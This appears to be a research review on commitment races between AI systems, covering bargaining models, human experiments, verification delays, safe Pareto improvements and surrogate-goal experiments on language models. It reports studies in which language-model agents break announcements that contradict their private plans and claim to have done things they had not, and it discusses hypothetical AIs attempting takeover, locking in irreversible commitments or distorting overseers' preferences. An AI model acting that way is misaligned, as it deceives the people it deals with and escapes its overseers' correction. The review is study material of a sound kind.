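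Caruana and Einav prove that almost every game with two players and two actions has a single equilibrium if both players can revise their plans often enough and the penalty for revising rises over time. The outcome depends on how much each player has at stake and how fast its penalty rises. The order of moves doesn't affect it, so players gain nothing by racing. The result extends to two players with more actions, but not in general to three or more players. It also requires each player to see the other's current plan, which a long verification delay would prevent.

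### Bargains that need everyone's consent

Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, studied three or more players who bargain in repeated rounds over how to divide a pie. At the start of each round, every player can try to commit to rejecting any offer below some threshold, and each attempt succeeds with a given probability. A randomly chosen player then drops its own commitment and proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the delay makes the pie worth less to everyone.

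If a majority is enough to pass a proposal, the players agree at once. The other players leave out anyone who demands too much, so the players undercut each other until nobody demands more than they could expect to get by waiting. This happens even if all but one of the players must agree.

Under a unanimity rule, nobody can be left out, and there is always an equilibrium with aggressive demands and delay. An equilibrium without delay exists only if each commitment attempt holds with a probability of at least (1/2)^(1/(n − 2)), where n is the number of players. This threshold is 50% for three players, 71% for four, 79% for five and 92% for ten.

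More reliable commitments help here because players are tempted to gamble when commitments might fail. Suppose three players share 100 units, and each round of delay reduces their value by 10%. In the equilibrium without delay, the two players who are not proposing each commit to 35, and the proposer keeps 30. If one of those commitments fails, that player will accept 30, and the proposer keeps the extra 5. The other non-proposing player could demand 40 to get those 5 units instead. This player gains 5 if the counterpart's commitment fails and loses 5 if it holds, so the gamble is worthwhile if failure is more likely than not. With more players, at least one commitment is more likely to fail, so the temptation grows.

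Reliable commitments make quick agreement possible but don't guarantee it. If commitments hold 90% of the time, three players may also settle into the aggressive equilibrium, in which only 19% of rounds end in agreement and each player can expect about 23 units instead of 33. Commitments in this model last only one round, so a clash delays agreement but the players can try again. AI systems in a permanent clash would not have that chance.

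### What people do in the laboratory

Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann tested Hamilton and Slutsky's game in *To Commit or Not to Commit* (2002), with participants playing the two firms. The predicted leader-follower outcomes were extremely rare. Players often produced the amounts expected if neither could lead, and sometimes they colluded. One reason was that followers learned to reward leaders who showed restraint and punish those who did not. In the numerical example above, a high-cost follower could punish the leader by producing 6 units instead of 2. This would turn its own profit of 4 into a loss of 12 but cut the leader's profit from 72 to 24.

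In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over 12 euros. In each pair, a proposer offered a division, which a responder could accept or reject. After a rejection, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds under one of three rules, with a new partner each round.

- Under the first rule, nobody could commit. The responder chose a minimum acceptable offer, but the proposer did not see it.
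- Under the second, the responder could commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer.
- Under the third, both could commit at the same time, and each then saw the other's commitment.

Commitments always held. If the players cared only about money, the responder should have committed to 10 euros under the second rule, leaving the proposer with 2. Chlaß and Miettinen made the same prediction for the third rule, because a proposer can always wait and adapt its offer to the responder's commitment.

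No responder committed to 10 euros. Most commitments were close to an equal split, with an estimated average of about 6.4 euros. Under the third rule, proposers also committed, although they had nothing to gain. By the last rounds, almost all commitments on both sides were for 5 or 6 euros. Efficiency, the share of the available money that pairs obtained, approached 100% in late rounds under both commitment rules. *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), the journal version, reports the same result.

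Pairs bargained less successfully without commitments. In the last round, they were 21 percentage points more likely to agree under the second rule than under the first, and 26 points more likely under the third. Because fewer deals fell through, responders earned over 2 euros more than without commitments, while proposers earned about the same.

A preference for equal splits cannot explain all of this. Proposers under the first rule had much the same power as responders under the second, but they used it more aggressively, and some claimed 10 euros or more. Chlaß and Miettinen think people respond to how much freedom others leave them. A responder who commits to half rules out a greedy offer but leaves the proposer a fair deal, and the proposer reciprocates. Participants whose answers to a separate questionnaire showed a concern for equal rights tended to behave as this explanation predicts.

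The experiment gives encouraging evidence about simultaneous commitments, but it does not test the q² result. Commitments in the experiment never failed, and theory allows peaceful outcomes in that case. The proposer could also do well by waiting, so the two sides were not in a symmetrical race.

Other experiments give less reason to expect restraint. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose a minimum offer and a cost for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more to credible commitments, but responders committed similarly whether or not they would first learn of the proposer's own commitment. The risk of a clash seemed to have little effect on them. In an earlier experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, one side bargained through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see, and whichever side sent the delegate gained. This resembles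 an owner sending out an AI agent with visible instructions, but no clash was possible because only one side could send a delegate.

### What carries over to AI systems

The models apply to AI systems more directly than the experiments do, because the players in the models understand the game and care only about their own payoffs. That is close to Kokotajlo's definition of a consequentialist. Which model fits best depends on how a system binds itself. An irreversible edit to its own code is like a commitment in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, where q would be the chance that the edit works as intended. A plan that becomes harder to change as a deadline approaches is closer to Caruana and Einav's model, in which there is much less reason to hurry to commit.

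The students in Jena shared a norm of equal division, which the players in the models lacked, and they could all see that half of 12 euros was 6. AI systems trained on human writing might learn the same norm, but these experiments involved only people. Even two systems that both want to be fair may disagree about what fairness requires. For example, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give different divisions when one side can use more of a resource than the other.

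The norm may also depend on knowing the size of the pie. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1995) models how bargaining strategies spread when successful ones become more common. If the size of the pie is certain, the winning strategy is to accept half or more and reject anything less, which leads to equal splits. If the size is uncertain, more flexible strategies tend to survive, which allows greedy ones to spread. AI systems that commit early may know little about what they will be dividing or how much the other side values it.

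The students also had time to learn. The chance of agreement rose by about 1.3 percentage points per round when only responders could commit and 2.1 points when both sides could, so the near-perfect efficiency was that of experienced players. Two AI systems that each make one irrevocable commitment would not have this chance to learn. They could practice beforehand against copies of themselves, but this might not prepare them for a counterpart with a different idea of a fair share.

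## Why it matters when AI systems gain the ability to commit

If AI systems have only one chance to commit, a lot depends on whether, by the time they can bind themselves, they can also check each other's commitments quickly and understand bargaining well enough to choose a sensible demand. The three abilities could arrive in any order, and some orders are more dangerous than others.

Developers may not be free to choose the order in which AI systems gain abilities. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) concludes a series of posts about conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which could do most of the intellectual work that people do). According to the series, AGIs could avoid some conflicts by making credible commitments and revealing private information, but two obstacles might stop them. First, adopting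 a technology that helps them cooperate may be risky when several powerful systems are emerging at once. For example, a system that opened its code to its rivals might show them how to attack it. Second, credible commitment may be very hard computationally. The series warns that developers could lock in designs that cannot solve these problems.

### Commitment before verification

An agent has little reason to make a commitment that nobody will ever be able to confirm, but it does have a reason if others will be able to confirm it late. In the CLR example, each system expects the other to find out eventually and give way.

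DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes this kind of delay. Two agents, Alice and Bob, start bargaining only when each knows which program, or bargaining procedure, the other has committed to. Before then, each can bind itself, prepare by thinking or building new abilities, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Each must choose while unsure what the other has done.

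A calculation illustrates how much the delay matters. Suppose A has just locked in a demand. B hasn't committed yet, but might do so at any moment, at an average rate of r times per day. B will hold back once it sees A's commitment, but it can't see it until t days have passed. If B's timing is random, the chance that B also locks in a demand during the delay is

1 − exp(−rt),

where exp(−rt) is the chance that B does nothing in that time. Somebody has to commit first, so if both agents have the same rate, this is also the chance that the whole race ends in a clash. The numbers below are hypothetical.

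| Rate of commitment (r) | Delay of 1 day | Delay of 0.1 day | Delay of 0.01 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per day | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 per day | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 100 per day | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

How often agents clash depends only on the product of r and t. If verification becomes ten times faster and agents also commit ten times sooner, they clash just as often as before.

AI systems could easily end up in the lower left of this table. Software can act in a fraction of a second, while checking what a trained system will do may take much longer. According to DiGiovanni, AIs might still have to develop interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's inner workings, among other things, before others can verify their commitments. If the owner can change the code after an inspection, as *Conditional Recall* warns, the counterpart has to keep inspecting.

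### Verification before commitment

If agents can check each other almost instantly, they will rarely commit without knowing what the other has done, but the one that commits first still has an advantage. Suppose an agent that commits alone gets 60 of 100 units and the other gets 40, while both get nothing if they clash. Each agent commits at a rate of either once a day (slow) or ten times a day (fast). The formula then gives these average payoffs, with A's listed first.

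| Verification delay | Both slow | A fast, B slow | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 day | 45, 45 | 51, 35 | 18, 18 |
| 0.01 day | 50, 50 | 57, 41 | 45, 45 |
| None | 50, 50 | 58, 42 | 50, 50 |

Shorter delays raise the payoffs in every column, but they also change the incentives. With a delay of 0.1 day, B does better to stay slow if A is fast, getting 35 rather than 18. With a delay of 0.01 day, each agent does better to be fast whatever the other does, and they end up with 45 each instead of 50. Fast verification makes a clash less likely, which weakens the fear that might have kept one of them slow.

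With no delay, the agents never clash, but by rushing they still lose the thinking they could have done if both had been slow. The table leaves out this loss and assumes that they commit at random moments. If both gain the ability to commit at the same instant and use it immediately, even very fast verification comes too late.

Verification also helps only if agents choose to check each other's commitments, and refusing to check can be a defense against high demands. In DiGiovanni's model, Alice might refuse to check Bob's commitments until she can commit to a more sophisticated program. If Bob does the same to her, neither can foresee a clash. Checking first may also reveal that an agent wants to avoid a clash, and its counterpart can then adopt a rule of demanding more from anyone who checks.

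*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that when agents can read each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and so more attractive, but the agents can also verify cooperative commitments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly reports that when agents can use resources to simulate each other, simulation can bring about cooperation if distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

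It is still better for agents to be able to verify each other's commitments before they start making them, because their first commitments can then be conditional. An agent can offer to cooperate with anyone who has verifiably made the same offer, but this is useless if nobody can check who has made it. If agents make unconditional commitments first, such an offer may reach a counterpart that is already bound and can no longer accept it.

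### Commitment before good reasoning about bargaining

Fast verification doesn't help agents that have already committed to bad demands. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two systems that go to war over the meaning of bullying. Reading each other's code perfectly when they met would not have prevented the war, because each had committed to its own definition years earlier.

A system that knows nothing about commitment races has no reason to rush to commit. The most dangerous stage may come after it learns that committing early can bring an advantage but before it understands how this can go wrong. DiGiovanni doubts that general progress in AI will necessarily bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. His informal impression is that current models, even with a lot of background, are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how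 agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. He notes that the range of conceptual tasks models can help with might soon grow quickly.

People can make the same mistake by handing a commitment to a machine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate it to an AI system. If the system then misreads the situation, nobody can stop it. The paper's main example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if Soviet leaders could no longer order one. The guarantee strengthened deterrence but left little chance of calling off a launch once the system was triggered.

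Leaving people a way to intervene may not be enough to prevent harm. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. The paper also warns that in a large network of agents, a few commitments could set off many others and do far more damage than the first few alone.

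Even a generous commitment can be a mistake if others can adapt to it. The paper mentions Red Lobster, a restaurant chain whose bankruptcy some people blamed on its "Endless Shrimp" offer. A company can withdraw a bad offer, but an AI system that has irreversibly edited its own code may be unable to withdraw its commitment.

### What current AI agents can bind themselves to

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* noted in 2025 that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread. Today's agents can make promises, but these aren't binding, and sometimes the agent couldn't keep them even if it tried.

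Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that an agent's tools and software cannot carry out. For example, a chatbot may promise a reminder tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. They gave five language models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four small models failed in 45.9% of their responses, either making empty promises or claiming to have done things they had not. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in 4.4%.

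Some of the test setups gave the models a suitable tool, such as a scheduler, but every model still sometimes made a promise without using the tool needed to keep it. Telling the small models how their software worked nearly halved their failures when they could not do what the user asked, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Telling a model what it can do is evidently not enough to make it keep its promises.

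Models often break promises that they could keep. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. The announcements were not binding, and the rate at which agents broke them varied heavily by game.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
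|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Where agents broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a private plan the agent had already written. The agents were not always trying to take advantage of others. In a game where diners split the bill, the Llama agents announced they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the group better off than if everyone had ordered expensive meals.

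When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding while others treated them as mere talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. An agent that treats its own or its counterpart's announcements as binding can therefore lose steadily to one that does not.

Reputation might restrain such agents, but *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs. The paper instead has agents write contracts that all of them can sign, so that an outside authority knows what they agreed to and can enforce it. It found that agents performed poorly when their situations were unequal, as they are in many real bargains.

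Agents can bind themselves when other software enforces the commitment. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a bargaining simulator in which language models make offers through tool calls and send ordinary messages separately. The simulator enforces the offers but not the messages.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* goes further by training agents to use such a device well. The agents are small learning programs, not language models. Each proposes an action, sees all the proposals and decides whether to accept the joint plan. If everyone accepts, the environment makes them carry it out; otherwise, they all choose freely.

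In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect whenever they had no agreement. They also learned to cooperate in a game where one player gains 2 and the other loses 1 if they choose different actions, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. By committing to several rounds at a time, the agents could take turns gaining 2, so that each had a net gain of 1 every two rounds. In a game about paying into a common fund, groups of up to ten agents accepted joint plans over 99% of the time.

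These results show that binding commitments can help self-interested agents cooperate, but they provide little evidence about commitment races. In these games, an agent can't bind itself alone and isn't bound until it has seen the whole plan, so it gains nothing by rushing. These rules also make the design an attractive model for real commitment devices, if developers can keep agents from using other devices that work unilaterally.

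Outside the laboratory, an agent with access to money could lock some of it into a smart contract. This can bind the agent more firmly than a promise, but only to the extent that the money matters to the agent and the software can detect whether the contract's conditions hold. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* says that cryptographic commitment devices also introduce security risks.

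Current agents can therefore bind themselves to particular offers, payments and joint plans, but only when something outside them enforces the commitment. They cannot reliably bind their future choices in general. Whoever runs a language model can usually retrain it, give it new instructions or shut it down, and a counterpart cannot easily rule this out. For now, the people who run agents are better placed to make binding commitments than the agents are.

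### Do language models endorse hasty commitments?

Models that cannot bind themselves can still advise people who can, and may help design systems that will, so it matters whether they recommend irreversible commitments too readily. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda includes plans to test this. The tests will check whether models suggest or endorse commitments that could rule out safe Pareto improvements later, including when a user asks for such a commitment. They will also check whether models commit in high-stakes situations without first gathering relevant information, even when they have a clear reason to gather it and enough time and tools.

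The plan is to start with conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and then use more realistic simulations, including a version of the board game Diplomacy. The agenda includes one preliminary example but no results, so how often models make this mistake is still unknown. DiGiovanni thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. He is also unsure how much can be learned about future models from the behavior of current ones.

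The existing experiments are a poor substitute for tests of binding commitment. Shi and colleagues measured whether models keep their word when they are free to break it. A model that often breaks promises might be cautious about a commitment it could never undo, or it might not notice the difference and make one just as casually.

### Would more advanced systems avoid the race unaided?

If superintelligent systems will handle commitments wisely, the order in which earlier systems gain their abilities may matter little. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that superintelligent systems have only two deadlines, neither of which forces them to decide in a hurry. An agent must choose its commitment before it simulates the other side and learns what that side has committed to. It must also choose before it has used too much computing power on the decision for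 the other side to simulate it.

The post also proposes a way to keep small mistakes from becoming disasters. Two agents commit to shares of a pie without looking at each other's commitments. If their demands add up to more than the whole pie, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie, whereas in the ordinary demand game they would lose all of it. The loss grows with the overlap. By the same rule, each would keep 38% if both demanded 60%, and 8% if both demanded 90%.

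This works well only if both agents use the same rule and agree on what counts as too much. Agents that define a fair share differently would disagree about that.

The post's author soon lost some confidence in the argument. Three days before withdrawing part of it, the author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but worried that agents might accidentally imagine each other accurately enough to be influenced. The more serious problem is agents that lock in harsh demands without considering how others will respond. Giving in to such an agent can't have encouraged its demand, so a sophisticated counterpart might plan to give in to these agents and refuse everyone else. But then blind commitment succeeds, provided the agent making it doesn't know it will. A crude early system could meet that condition more easily than a superintelligent one.

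A commenter on the post replied that refusing such a demand punishes the earlier decision to make it. If many agents made themselves as unyielding as rocks in order to exploit others, everyone would learn to distrust rocks and refuse them too. The post's author thought this might be a better account of why races end fairly, but had become less certain that they do end fairly. The reply assumes that the crude agent's choice depends on how others would treat it, which is less likely the less the agent thinks ahead.

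Greater intelligence may also help less than it seems. As an AI system improves, it becomes more likely to beat a given human at Go, but no more likely to beat an equally improved copy of itself. Bargaining is somewhat similar, because when all sides become cleverer, they find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to trick each other into accepting a slightly smaller share. Coordination might improve faster than trickery, but that would need a separate argument.

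The post is also about an unusual situation, in which two superintelligent systems are so far apart that they can influence each other only through simulation. Systems on the same planet face other deadlines, because a rival may announce its commitment, grow stronger or attack while they are still thinking.

DiGiovanni is concerned about what happens before anyone builds a superintelligent system. He agrees that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any effort by people today, but he does not think this is certain enough to rely on. Early AIs, or the people working with them, might hastily make crude commitments that their successors can't undo, even if those successors understand bargaining better.

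An AI that is trying to do what people want should ask them before it does anything it can't undo, which ought to prevent many irreversible mistakes. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk series, the AI might unintentionally distort its overseers' preferences, or a catastrophe might leave them unable to correct its misunderstandings. The series also says that trustworthy AI assistants could later do much of the research on avoiding conflict, and much faster than people can now, so it recommends concentrating on work that can't wait, such as keeping those assistants from locking in bad commitments early on.

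A sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal, which is a harmless added goal meant to draw threats away from what the AI really values. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests the developers could make an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people, which would carry little risk.

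## What commitment abilities safe Pareto improvements need, and how early

An exception for surrogate goals would help only if the AI could convince other agents that it had adopted one. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). SPIs make conflict less harmful without requiring anyone to give up a demand, but they all depend on commitments that other agents can trust.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and Oesterheld then developed the more general theory of SPIs.

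### How a safe Pareto improvement works

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can either send the army to demand the desert or hold back. If both send the army, there is a devastating war.

The parliaments don't know what their commissions will decide, but they can change the commissions' instructions. Each publicly tells its commission to leave the army at home, and to treat a clash between unarmed delegations as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same decision as before, so they should choose the same way. The table shows what the countries actually get, with Aliceland's payoff first.

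| What the commissions choose | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, so the parliaments can agree to the change without predicting which row will occur. But each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would face an armed neighbor and get −5.

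DiGiovanni defines SPIs more generally. Let p be the list of strategies that the agents would otherwise use, and let U(p) be the resulting payoffs, one for each agent. An SPI is a transformation f of these strategies such that

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p,

where the inequality holds for each agent separately. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, also require that somebody gains for at least one p.

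An SPI is "safe" because the inequality holds for every p. An ordinary compromise doesn't have this property. In Chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 0 on average, but a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 1 and so refuses. Two overconfident drivers can still agree to an SPI. Similarly, Kokotajlo's two systems with different definitions of bullying could have kept disagreeing about what was fair and still agreed to fight about it less destructively.

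### Deflecting a threat with a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative ads unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can prepare by giving his agent the extra goal of stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money. If the agent cares about this exactly as much as about the ads, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead.

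Suppose the agent gives in to 60% of such threats and the ads would cost Bob $2,000. Under the original arrangement, Alice carries out 40% of her threats, which costs Bob an average of $800 per threat made. With the surrogate goal, she is just as likely to get her way and still loses $100 when she doesn't, but the threats she carries out cost Bob nothing.

Alice has no reason to prefer the new threat, since both work equally well for her. DiGiovanni suggests a small discount, so that the agent is as likely to give in when Alice threatens to burn $95 as when she threatens to spend $100 on ads. A larger discount could compensate her for the risk that the agent doesn't care about the surrogate goal. Bob could also make his agent resist the original threats more firmly, but this may backfire if Alice never notices the surrogate goal and threatens him with ads.

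The surrogate goal has to bind Bob as well as his agent. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like the agent to refuse her demand, because he loses nothing if she burns it. If he can still overrule the agent, Alice will go back to threatening him with ads. She also has to be able to see that the agent minds both outcomes equally before she chooses her threat. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that either side may lack the information needed to compare how attractive the two threats are.

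Bob can adopt a surrogate goal alone, without making it conditional on any promise from Alice. Alice only needs the ability to make credible threats, which she already had.

### Renegotiating after a clash

A renegotiation program requires commitments from both sides. In DiGiovanni's doomsday-device example, two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor, and each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands 50% and B's demands 80%, so B's device goes off.

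Each system can replace its program with a version that works as follows.

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, act exactly as the original program would have done.
2. If it is, make the same demand as before.
3. If the demands clash, propose a less costly outcome, such as "both attempt takeover, without any doomsday devices".
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, go ahead with the original conflict.

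A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so neither has gained bargaining power. They still fight, but the device doesn't go off.

The promise in the fourth step must bind an agent even if the agent later regrets making it. DiGiovanni mentions a version in which the agents simulate a war and accept its outcome. The loser would then have to hand over real territory while its real army was still intact.

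The promise is also conditional on the other side's program, so each program must be able to read the other. A needs to know both what B's program will do and what it would have done if A had refused to renegotiate. If B demands 80% from agents that refuse but 95% from those that renegotiate, A's willingness to renegotiate raises B's demand. To rule this out, A has to work out how B's program would have responded to A's original program and confirm that the demand is the same.

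DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents can read each other's code well enough to do this. They prove that an agent will then always be willing to switch to some renegotiation program if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. This is because the agent gets what it would have got anyway unless the programs agree on a new outcome, which will be at least as good for it.

The agents might still disagree about the new outcome. In another of the paper's examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting in one of three slots. The first is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, no meeting happens and both sides get 0. The assistants could agree in advance to fall back on the third slot, but each might hold out for a fallback it likes better.

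DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. They show that, under similar assumptions, each agent can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, each agent is guaranteed 1. If some efficient outcome would give an agent nothing, that agent isn't guaranteed anything more, though getting nothing may still be much better than having a doomsday device go off.

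DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda notes that the published algorithm offers the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this flaw, but he had not yet confirmed that formally.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Reading another agent's code or motives in advance may be impossible, especially if people make the decisions in their heads. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for SPIs that rely only on promises whose breach anyone can detect by watching the players' actions. Courts could enforce such promises, or players could keep them to protect their reputations.

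Their main example is a dispute between two countries over a sea route opened by melting ice. Each country can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, they share control, which is worth 2 to each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war, and each gets -10.

Instead of acting directly, the countries write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. This is called a token game, because the words have no effect by themselves. A treaty specifies what the countries must do for each pair of words, and it often uses a lottery to choose between outcomes. Some lotteries include outcomes, such as one country controlling the whole route, that are worth more in total than the usual ones but that the countries would not reach on their own.

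The treaty turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2. Joint control therefore rises from 2 to 3.2, the winner's 5 stays the same, and the loser's 0 becomes 2. Because all payoffs change by the same formula, the countries have no reason to choose differently from before. By this formula, a war worth −10 becomes an outcome worth −4. (The paper's table has −5.5, which doesn't fit the formula.)

The −4 shows how strong a commitment the treaty requires. The countries could produce it by tossing a coin to choose between joint control and a real naval war. If both write "navy" and the coin selects war, they have to fight even though both would rather not. If they could agree to skip the war, "navy" would be safer to write, and the game would no longer be equivalent to the original.

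Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study two other kinds of promise. Players can promise not to use certain actions, which is easy to check but helps only in some games. They can also promise to replace any wasteful result with a better one, if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. The second kind is more powerful, but few players can prove what they would have done. A player could, for example, if others already knew it was planning to copy a public figure's strategy.

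More SPIs are possible when players can make more kinds of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested which commitment abilities made an SPI possible in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting players commit to pay each other made token games much more useful. Letting them commit to destroy some of their own payoff also helped, but it can't make both players better off in games where ordinary token games offer no SPI. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because the players could argue over how to divide the gains.

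The table compares what the different approaches require.

| Approach | What must be binding | What the other side must be able to check | What it is conditional on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal | The agent's concern for the surrogate | That the concern is real, before making a threat | Nothing the other side has promised |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer's delegation | Instructions to a delegate | That the delegate follows them, before play | Matching instructions from the other side |
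| DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation | A whole program, including its fallback | The code, including how it would have answered other programs | A renegotiation program that proposes the same outcome |
| Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games | Actions that a treaty assigns to each token outcome | What the players did, after play | Everyone joining the treaty |

Token games need the least insight into how an AI system works, so they could be available first, but they need an outside enforcer. AI agents may have little reputation to lose, and courts may be unable to restrain a system strong enough to attempt takeover. Renegotiation programs could work without an outside enforcer, but they need the most transparency.

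### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could behave as if they had a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

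They compared four methods.

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the message contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
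- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The three-step procedure kept the steps separate so that the model that responds sees only an ordinary threat. A model that recognized the threat as a surrogate might refuse more often, because the threat can't really hurt the user.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses per scenario. They also tested the models in 1,216 other situations where someone might burn money but no one was making a threat. A model with a good surrogate goal should behave normally in these situations. For example, it should not campaign against artists who burn banknotes.

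| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Average change in behavior without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step procedure was therefore the best overall. It also had little or no effect on general ability, whereas the single prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

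The models, which also included GPT-4, are several generations old, and newer ones might follow a single prompt better. The researchers had to adjust the prompts to get a useful baseline. In early tests, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The scenarios were simple, with only two possible responses and an obvious surrogate for each threat.

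The experiment shows that producing the right behavior is feasible, but not how to make that behavior credible. None of the agents was bound in any strong sense, since whoever ran them could still change them. The threateners were characters in a story who never inspected the agent, so the experiment did not test whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. A counterpart might find the three-step procedure easier to audit than a fine-tuned model, because it consists of readable code and prompts, but would still have to confirm that the agent was using it.

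### Why surrogate goals may have to come first

DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals "arguably" work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, because whoever sets the demands should have something to lose if a threat is carried out.

Suppose a developer fixes its AI's demand this year and plans to add a surrogate goal next year. Suppose also that demanding 50 units leads to conflict 10% of the time, and demanding 80 leads to conflict 40% of the time. The AI gets what it demands if there is no conflict, and a carried-out threat does 100 units of damage to whatever it targets.

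| Demand | Chance of conflict | Average payoff if the damage counts | Average payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| 80 | 40% | 8 | 48 |

An AI that already has the surrogate goal counts the damage as a loss and demands 50. The developer doesn't care about the surrogate and knows that future threats will target it, so the developer chooses 80. The threatener then gets less and has to carry out its threats four times as often. It would do better to threaten what the developer values instead of the surrogate, so the arrangement no longer benefits both sides.

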